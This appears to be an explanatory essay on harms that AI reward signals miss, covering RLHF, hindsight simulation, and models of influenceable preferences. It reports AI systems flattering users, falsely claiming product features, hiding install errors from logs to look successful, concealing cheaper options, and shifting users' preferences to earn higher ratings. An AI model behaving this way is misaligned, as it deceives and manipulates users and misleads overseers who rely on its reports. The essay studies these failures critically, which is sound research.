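# AI harms that come late or through people's minds, and that reward signals miss

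## What a reward signal records and what it leaves out

Some of the harm from AI systems appears weeks or months after the output that led to it. Some of it occurs when an output changes what a person believes, wants or feels, and the person acts on that change. Both kinds are hard to account for with the usual methods of training AI, which depend on scores that people or programs give during an interaction or soon after it. These scores make up a system's *reward signal*, the number or preference label that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others. Chatbots have one, and so do the feeds that choose posts and videos on social media.

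### How scores change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company runs the procedure. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them. It then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Each update makes small changes to the numbers inside the model that determine which words it produces. These changes depend only on the rating, so two responses with the same rating are treated the same, regardless of what happens to the people who read them.

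Where do the ratings come from? In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. Raters compare candidate answers and mark the better one, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. People are too slow to rate everything a model writes during training, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. The usual way of doing this, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relies on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a number r and assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

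1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, the model predicts that they will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that best match the choices raters made. The reward model then scores answers, and those choices are its only information about what people want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such data a proxy signal, because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer and developers collect preferences instead.

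Ordinary users can replace paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users attach to its responses. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive one, and used it alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores were lower. Its tone also became more bubbly. When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

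A score doesn't have to come from a person. Another model can judge the answers, which is called AI feedback, or a program can check something definite, such as whether a sum is right, which is called a verifiable reward. A survey with the same main title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers both. Developers mix these sources. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers when choosing its signals.

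A feed's output is its choice of what to show next, and the score for that choice comes from what viewers do. Meta's page *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists the predictions behind its ranking of short videos, including how long someone will watch and whether they will click, like, finish or hide the video. The system gives each video a relevance score and shows the highest first. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the published code of the social network X similarly predicts fifteen actions, including replies, viewing time and blocks of the author, and weighs them into a single score. Such systems learn their predictions from past behaviour, so a feed shows more of whatever held people's attention before. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points out that feeds use clicks and viewing time as stand-ins for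 what people value, and that these measures don't always match it.

### The reward window

A hypothetical case shows the limits of such scores. A woman asks an assistant about a quarrel with her brother, and it tells her he is at fault. Within a minute she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She then breaks off contact with him, and five months later she is isolated and depressed.

Of this, only the text of the chat and the thumbs-up can affect training. The *reward window* is the stretch of time and the set of facts that can affect the reward given to an output. In her case, it lasts about a minute.

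The limit on facts matters as much as the limit on time. The record left out the brother's side of the quarrel and whether she had anyone else to turn to, though both were already facts when she pressed the button. Meta's reward model for hearts was given at most ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt and the response. Each training example also included whether the user had left a heart, but nothing more. Anderson and colleagues make the same complaint about assistants in general, that training on the current user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible.

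Waiting longer to measure does not by itself solve this problem. Han and colleagues mention that a developer could reward a response when the user comes back the next day, and they chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to remain active in their second week. They also warn that very long-term signals are harder to model. If a developer rewarded that second-week return directly, the signal would cover two weeks, but it would add only that the woman had opened the app again, which an isolated person might do more often.

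A paid rater who reads her conversation can guess that she may become isolated and mark the answer down. But the rater does not see the isolation itself, so the score depends on the accuracy of the guess, and experimental evidence suggests that raters often guess wrong. Replacing the rater with a model does not supply the missing facts. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and note that even methods built on written principles generally judge isolated outputs.

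### Delayed harm and mediated harm

*Delayed harm* is harm that appears after the reward window has closed. *Mediated harm* is harm that reaches its victim through a change in someone's beliefs, preferences or mood. The woman's depression is both. It came five months after the thumbs-up, too late for the rating to reflect it, and it came through her new certainty about her brother and her decision to cut him off.

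Harm can come late without depending on a change in anyone's beliefs. Suppose an assistant writes a payroll program in October, and it passes every test its owner runs. When a new tax year begins in January, the program applies the wrong threshold and underpays forty people.

Harm can also pass through a person's mind without coming late. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. Some talked to a model set up to show *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and the others talked to a model without it. After the chat, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% higher than the other group on being in the right, and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise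 repair things. They also thought the responses were better. The study measured intentions, not later conduct, but a single conversation was enough to produce the change. If one of these people had sent a cold message to a brother during the chat, it would have hurt him immediately.

His hurt would still be missing from the score, because he does not rate the answer. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) counts people in his position as a separate group of victims, whom a system can harm even though they have never used it.

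### Harm that a grader could have seen

A fault in the text itself is different, because raters have the information they need to score it correctly. If the assistant had urged the woman to smash her brother's windows, any rater who read the answer could have marked it down. If raters miss such answers, the developer can write clearer instructions, hire more careful people or add another grader. Meta's safety reward model, trained to detect and penalise harmful responses, is one such grader.

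The answer about the brother may contain no flaw for a grader to find. The same words could be sound advice to a woman whose brother had been stealing from her for years. Whether they harm this woman depends on what her brother did, who else she has and what she does next, which no grader, however careful, can learn from the answer alone.

A single case can involve both behaviour that is visible in the conversation and effects that come later. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that, among other changes, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A careful reader could recognise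 much of this behaviour, and some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But testers could not see what users went on to do after those conversations.

### Side effects and rewarded influence

A harm that falls outside the reward window may or may not become more common with training, depending on what determines the reward.

An *unrewarded side effect* is a change in a person or the world that doesn't affect the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. *Rewarded influence* is a change in a person that raises the reward, so training encourages it. A rough test is whether the same answer would be expected to score lower if it didn't change the person.

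The woman may have pressed the thumbs-up button because the answer was quick and clear. In that case she would have pressed it just as readily had the assistant taken her brother's side, and her new opinion of him is an unrewarded side effect. Or she may have pressed it because she felt vindicated. Then the change of opinion helped to earn the reward, and training on thousands of users like her will make answers that produce it more common. Her isolation did not affect the reward in either case. But if she was rewarding vindication, training favours something that leads to isolation, so isolation can become more common even though no score depends on it.

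Data on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, contain signs of both patterns. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. But approval fell well below average where the conversation showed that users had already acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had drafted. The records of such cases often include regret, but the ratings could not reflect regret that came a month later.

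Anthropic's reward model did not simply reproduce users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with the help of AI, sampled 32 answers from Claude for each, and had the reward model choose the best answer from larger and larger batches. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, their share should have risen as the batches grew, but it barely moved in either direction. These results suggest that the reward model is close to neutral, while users' thumbs ratings suggest that users reward influence. The comparison is tentative because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

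If a model already has a bad habit, a reward signal that neither encourages nor discourages the habit leaves it in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy, one such habit, through every stage of openly documented training runs and traces it mainly to the earlier stages, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and from example answers.

### The argument in five premises

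The case for concern about these harms runs as follows.

1. Training favours outputs that score well.
2. Scores depend only on what lies in the reward window.
3. Some serious harms lie outside the reward window.
4. What scores well is sometimes neutral towards those harms and sometimes promotes them.
5. Other safeguards do not reliably catch those harms.

Conclusion: trained systems can cause such harms while their scores rise.

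The conclusion is only about what can happen, not how often it happens or how bad it gets. It does not follow from the first three premises alone, because a harm that nobody records might still become rarer as scores rise if the answers people like on the day also left them better off months later. According to premise 4, this is not always the case.

Premise 5 covers all the other checks between a trained model and its users. OpenAI describes several: standard test sets, trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and live experiments on a small fraction of users. Output filters are another such check, but they work on one response at a time. Ifländer and colleagues observe that when harm builds up over many exchanges, there may be no single response to flag.

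## Harm that appears after the rating has been given

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. Answer A scores 1.0 immediately but has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 5 after 90 days, so its expected value is 1.0 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. Answer B scores 0.6 and causes no later loss, so it is the better answer. Training on the immediate score selects A because that score leaves out the later loss.

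Raters could prevent this by marking A down, but only if they think the loss is likely enough. A rater who puts the chance of the loss at p will value A at 1 − 5p, which is more than 0.6 whenever p is below 8%, so a rater who thinks the risk is 5% will still prefer A. Raters also make this forecast just after reading the answer, which may have assured them that problems are rare.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

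Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate what a person expects from an answer from what the answer is likely to bring. They start from the person's utility, the sum of the rewards the person receives after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. They then define two averages of it:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

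Here s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, for example which features a television has, and z is the person's state of mind at that point. EU(s, z) is the utility the person can expect given both. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. The foresight value takes s from b, the person's own beliefs, which depend on z. The hindsight value takes s from P, the predictions of a *world model*, a program that predicts outcomes from information w. Developers can leave the conversation out of w.

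A conversation changes z, and through z it can change b. A shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution expects 8K pictures, so her foresight value rises whether or not the claim is true. Her state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what she buys, but her belief doesn't change whether the television has the feature.

The same thing can happen with answer A. If a reassuring sentence lowers the rater's estimate of the risk from 30% to 5%, A's foresight value rises from −0.5 to 0.75. A now scores higher than B, although its hindsight value is still −0.5. The change in the rater's belief is rewarded influence, and it adds 1.25 points to A's foresight value.

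Liang and colleagues propose to remove this incentive with *hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the evaluator has seen the real or simulated consequences of an output. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a world model to simulate what the person does next and how it turns out before the evaluator rates the conversation.

The simulation has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the error in comparing two ways of answering is at most

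γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for each step and R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. If each day counts for 1% less than the day before, this limit halves about every 69 days. The limit shrinks smoothly, but a particular harm may arrive all at once. A simulation that stops at day 30 shows none of the loss that answer A can cause on day 90.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

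To test the method, the team built three settings in which a chatbot advises customers: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each customer can choose one of three options or none, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each option has a price and eight features, but only the chatbot sees the full table of features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes.

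The team collected 11,000 comparisons between two conversations for each setting. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer picked the better conversation without knowing how the purchase had turned out. Under *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned whether the chosen item met the requirement.

True utility ran from −1 to 1. Buying an item that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1 and one at twice that price scored 0.5. The team put satisfaction ratings on the same scale.

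They also compared two training procedures. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The final figures for Llama-2-7B in the shop were as follows:

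| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the three televisions had it. The results were similar for restaurants and courses, where training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and training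 with hindsight raised utility.

Training in the shop also affected unrelated tasks. TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, includes tasks that check whether a model invents facts. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on these tasks was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The team then recruited 200 people online. Each consulted one of two versions of Llama-3-8B about a purchase, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it, and participants rated the service again. The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the model trained with hindsight, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight model. In the second ratings,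 the immediate-feedback model scored 2.65 and the hindsight model 3.71. The hindsight model also had higher true utility (0.43 against −0.16) and a lower rate of regret, measured by returns (23% against 64%).

These results are strong evidence that people can rate bad advice highly, and that a little information about the outcome can correct the rating. They are weaker evidence about harm that people experience, because the median participant finished in under five minutes and no one received a television.

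### Delay and concealment

When the customer rated the shop's chatbot, the fact that spoiled the purchase was already in the chatbot's table but concealed from the customer. An evaluator with access to the table could have caught the false claim immediately. Delay is a different obstacle. The payroll program applies the wrong threshold in January, and a careful inspector could have found that mistake in October if the government had published the new threshold by then, but not if the government first announced it in December.

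*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happens. The raters form a belief about the rest and tend to prefer whichever course of events seems better under that belief. Given enough comparisons, training then maximises how good the system's conduct looks to the raters, which may differ from how good it is.

The overestimation error is the amount by which events look better than they are, or zero if they don't look better. The underestimation error is the amount by which events look worse than they are. Compared with a reference system, a system shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the raters. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its true performance is worse, because it has given up some performance to make a good impression.

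An AI agent that installs software can show deceptive inflation by redirecting error messages away from the log. If raters who see a clean log rarely suspect this, hiding a failure gets a higher reward than reporting it. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed, but there would be no time to discuss the next steps.

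The main theorem compares a system that looks best to the raters but is not best with one that is best but does not look best to them. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because it looks better than the second but performs worse, so it has a larger gap between how well it appears to perform and how well it does perform. That gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the first system must have higher overestimation error, lower underestimation error or both.

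The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to raters, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to what they believe happened. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the system that scores best. Real raters and training meet these conditions only roughly, though Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also describe a case with no gap, in which a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly would score it correctly without seeing anything. Similarly, someone who knew about the 30% risk could value answer A correctly on the first day.

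The same mathematics covers delayed harm if everything after the rating is treated as events the raters cannot observe. Deceptive inflation then means raising false hopes about the future. Delay needs different remedies, however, because full logs, better tools and more time for raters reduce concealment but cannot reveal a loss that has not happened yet.

More raters may not help either, because adding them tends to cancel out random mistakes but not a shared optimism about what happens after 90 days. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when evaluators' errors follow a pattern that an agent can learn, a robustly capable agent trained on their feedback will generalise in undesirable ways.

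### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could instead wait and ask people again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, using a browser extension called BITE. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated their chatbot conversations as they happened. When an email on a similar subject arrived, the extension prompted them to rate the earlier conversation again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, and a colleague then explained that the policy was no longer in force.

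This is a small, exploratory study. The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the changes in the other four qualities in that analysis were not significant. Most of the conversations were about homework. The extension also could not distinguish emails that showed a consequence of the chatbot's answer from emails that merely shared its vocabulary. Asking again can also change the rating, and one participant became more wary of the chatbot's flattery because of the repeated questions.

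Longer waits make it harder to tell which output caused an outcome. Someone who receives 20 answers a day from an assistant has received 1,800 by day 90. If this person is then worse off by 5, the developer could subtract 5 from the reward for every one of those answers. Over many users, the undeserved penalties would average out, because harmless answers come before good and bad outcomes alike, while answers like A come before bad outcomes more often. This works only if chance, and not the user's situation, determined which answer the user got. Otherwise, sensible advice about debt would look harmful because people who ask about debt are already in trouble. Even when chance decides, up to 1,799 harmless answers are penalized in each case, so the developer needs a great many users to identify the harmful ones.

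Assigning blame is easier when the whole sequence of events is on record. *HINT-SD* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that carry out long tasks. After a failed attempt, a second model reads the record, picks out a step that contributed to the failure and writes feedback for that step. Feedback placed there helped more than the same feedback given from the start of the task. The chosen steps were spread across the whole attempt, so blaming the first or last step would often have been wrong. But the second model had a complete record and a clear failure to explain. There is no such record of the 90 days between a conversation and a depression, and the person spends most of that time away from the assistant.

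A developer can avoid blaming individual answers by comparing two versions of a model. Chance assigns each user to one version, and the developer measures how the users are doing 90 days later. The number of people this takes depends on d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to roughly

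people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and halving the difference quadruples that number. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 16 / 0.0025 = 6,400 people per group, or about 6,280 without rounding the numerator.

A study of 12,800 people is hard to run even for a company with millions of users, because someone has to measure their mood, finances or friendships, and most such facts are not in a chat log. If only half of them answer the survey after 90 days, the developer must start with 25,600, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. To count harm to users' friends and colleagues as well, the developer might have to assign whole groups to one version or the other. In an example from Naqvi and colleagues, with groups of 20 whose members resemble each other slightly, this nearly doubles the number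 of people needed.

Severe harms can be easier or harder to detect than this, depending on how common they are. If 30% of the people who receive answer A suffer a loss, and nobody who receives B does, about 20 people per group would be enough to detect it. If a new model doubles the rate of a rare disaster from one user in a thousand to two, detecting the increase takes about 23,500 people per group by the same guide's formula for proportions, and a developer would need to know which disaster to look for.

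Including a day-90 survey in the score also creates a problem that more participants cannot solve, because anything that changes the person's answer can earn reward. A system can change the answer by helping the person, but also by lowering their expectations, discouraging second opinions, or persuading them that a bad outcome was unavoidable. A rating given within a minute does not reward the system for what the person comes to believe over the next three months, but a day-90 survey can. Objectives based on long-term well-being have the same problem. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and reports that they are growing when they are not. Their theorem does not cover this case, because they assume that what raters see depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the system's actions. Training on immediate approval can already teach a model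 to exploit vulnerable users, and a longer window gives it more time to influence them.

### Harms that a simulator does not model

Simulated hindsight avoids much of this. It takes seconds, it follows one conversation at a time, and the chatbot in training cannot alter the table of products that determines the outcome. However, a simulator cannot show harms it does not model.

Liang and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that errors in the world model are independent of what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot has no incentive to exploit them. Their results support this for simulators that are merely inaccurate. True utility was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 for the much larger model.

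Leaving a harm out of the simulation is worse than simulating it inaccurately. If the simulator never produces the loss on day 90, answer A still gets 1.0 in hindsight, and training selects it as before. Something similar happened in the shop when a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome correctly showed that the racks were adjustable but left out the cheaper machine. The team presents this as a failure case and notes that partial hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

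Even when a simulator includes a harm, the ratings can fail to reflect it. Suppose an evaluator sees one simulated future for each of two answers and marks the better one. Answer A causes no loss in 70% of the simulations and scores 1.0, but it scores −4 in the other 30%. Answer B always scores 0.6. A wins most of the comparisons because each one records which answer did better, but not by how much. Developers could account for the size of the loss by showing evaluators many futures for each answer or by asking for a numerical score.

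Inflated forecasts are much harder to prevent when the harm is mediated. The protection against them relies on a world model that is not given the conversation. This is easy to arrange for a television, whose features do not depend on what anyone says about it. But to predict whether the woman who quarrelled with her brother will end up isolated, the simulator has to take account of the advice and predict how she will react to it. Advice that wrongly reassures her may also make the simulator's forecast too optimistic.

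Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shop customer with human participants in ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time, though it only had to choose from a few options. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a broader test, in which 451 people and 31 language models played the user in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, which is evidence against simulated hindsight improving automatically as models do.

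In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran similar retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a harm that falls mainly on these groups would be especially easy to miss. Both studies concern behaviour within a conversation, and predicting someone's next three months is presumably harder.

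A simulator can search for consequences instead of checking outcomes against a fixed table. In *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, and so on. The model labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would come within days, months or years. It then picks out the groups of people most affected, describes their likely concerns, and uses these descriptions to revise the advice. The revised advice can serve as training data. The method improved results by more than 20% on a new set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm.

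This widens the range of harms a simulator can show, but only to events that a language model generates. The search also stops once every event at the current stage seems unlikely, so it may never reach a rare disaster at the end of an improbable chain. Sun and colleagues had another language model write the 100 test prompts and a person check them, so the prompts may leave out the same harms as the simulator.

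Simulated hindsight is therefore most useful where developers already know what kind of harm to expect and have the facts that determine it, such as a product's features or a loan's terms. Follow-up studies of real users could make it useful in more situations. If a study found that answers like A lead to a loss in 30% of cases, developers could add this finding to the simulator, and evaluators would see the loss without waiting 90 days for each new answer.

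## Influence on the person who gives the feedback

A user reads an answer before rating it, so the answer may have changed the person judging it. Training can therefore favour answers that influence users in ways that earn higher ratings, even if nobody intends this.

### How training finds influence without a plan

Suppose a chatbot gets many messages from people who are angry with a relative. By chance, 2% of its answers tell the user that they are entirely in the right. Users feel vindicated by these answers and give 60% of them a thumbs-up, compared with 40% of the others. The developer collects the approved answers and trains the next version to write answers like them. The share of vindicating answers in this collection is

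(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

If the next version reproduces that mix, it vindicates users 3% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds of a vindicating answer by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After ten rounds, 54% of the answers vindicate the user, and after twenty, more than 98% do. The approval rate rises from about 40% to almost 60%, so the model appears to be improving.

This can happen without the chatbot having a goal or any idea what users feel. Some answers happened to change people in a way that led to a thumbs-up, and the developer kept those answers.

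The same process can fit answers to particular users. If most people dislike flattery and a few love it, flattering everyone lowers the score, but flattering only those few raises it. Training will tend to produce this selective flattery if something in the messages reveals which users love it.

This kind of training can only change how often the model gives answers it already gives. If the model had given no vindicating answers at the start, it would have given none after training.

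### Informing, persuading and manipulating

People often consult an assistant because they want to change their minds, so a change of mind is not in itself harmful. Informing someone means giving them true, relevant facts and leaving the conclusion to them. Persuading someone means arguing for a conclusion with reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulating someone means changing them by bypassing their judgement, for example with a false claim or by playing on an insecurity.

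An assistant could inform the woman who quarrelled with her brother by pointing out that the message she pasted contains an apology. It could try to persuade her by arguing that one quarrel is a poor reason to end a relationship, or try to manipulate her by saying that only weak people forgive. She might give any of these responses a thumbs-up.

Philosophers often distinguish rational persuasion, which preserves a person's autonomy, from manipulation, which undermines it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites a definition of this kind by Susser and colleagues. One sign of manipulation is that people feel played when they find out. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related contrast between philosophical discussion and rhetoric, which aims to change views for a practical purpose whether or not this helps anyone find the truth. Training on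 approval resembles rhetoric in this respect, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the answer was true or false.

Encouragement that a person later endorses is a harder case. Suppose a man asks whether he should leave his office job and train as a nurse. About half the people in his position finish the course, but the assistant tells him nearly everyone does. He enrols, finishes, and two years later is grateful, because he would never have dared to enrol otherwise.

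His gratitude is some evidence that the change was good for him, but only weak evidence that the assistant treated him properly. The encouragement helped make him the person who is now grateful. If he had stayed in the office, he might have been just as glad. Training for later approval could also make matters worse. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the worry that a model might push people into things they don't want because it predicts they will benefit in the long run.

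It seems better to ask how the change came about. The man based his decision on a figure he did not know was false, so he could not weigh it properly. That was manipulation, even though he benefited. If the assistant had given him the true figure and argued that he was well suited to the work, that would have been persuasion, even if he had dropped out and regretted it. Whether someone was manipulated is therefore a separate question from whether they were harmed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, with one set of metrics for how often a model uses manipulative techniques and another for how those techniques affect people's beliefs and behaviour.

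This test does not settle every case, because an assistant can be honest throughout and still change what someone cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that when people change their preferences because they have learned something, a system can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. When their values change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. If the trainee nurse comes to care less about money and more about his patients, he has not corrected a mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. It adds that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, but a rating does not contain that information.

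### A model of preferences that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. Researchers usually describe a decision-making system with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five components:

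- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′, given their present states and the AI's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to that step.

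An action can change θ, because T covers the person as well as the world. The same step can then receive a different reward, since R depends on θ.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing, which counts as 0. Bob starts out disliking such content and rates each showing −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each showing +100. If the system shows him the content three times, the total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his later ones. If Bob rates each showing as it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

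No course of action is best by both sets of preferences, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans over at least three steps. With two steps, the loss and the gain from converting him cancel out.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If the person gives a higher average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because causing the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the extra reward continues at every later step.

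Shortening a system's planning horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of influence but creates it for others. In another example, clickbait gets a high reward at once but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

The mathematics also does not determine whether influence is bad. The same numbers could apply if Bob were replaced by a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, but many people would think those lessons worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence neutrally, as any difference between how the person's reward function develops and how it would have developed with an AI that did nothing. The inactive AI is their *baseline*, the alternative with which they compare an outcome.

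### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

A developer who accepts this model has to decide whose evaluation the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
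| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown, and can still cause unwanted change |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone, and can still cause unwanted change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Rules out good influence and often permits only inaction |
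| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

A system that follows only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In the example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every step at −10. The same example counts against natural shifts reward and privileged reward.

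ParetoUD is the most cautious objective in the table. It first discards any policy that the person would consider worse than having no AI in at least one cognitive state they could reach. From the remaining policies, it picks one that cannot be improved by the standards of one cognitive state without becoming worse by those of another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the first step. The other seven objectives can all select policies that this step would discard.

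Under simplifying assumptions, existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning recommender systems to the real-time reward objective, because clicks reflect the user's state at that moment. They compare standard RLHF to the final reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

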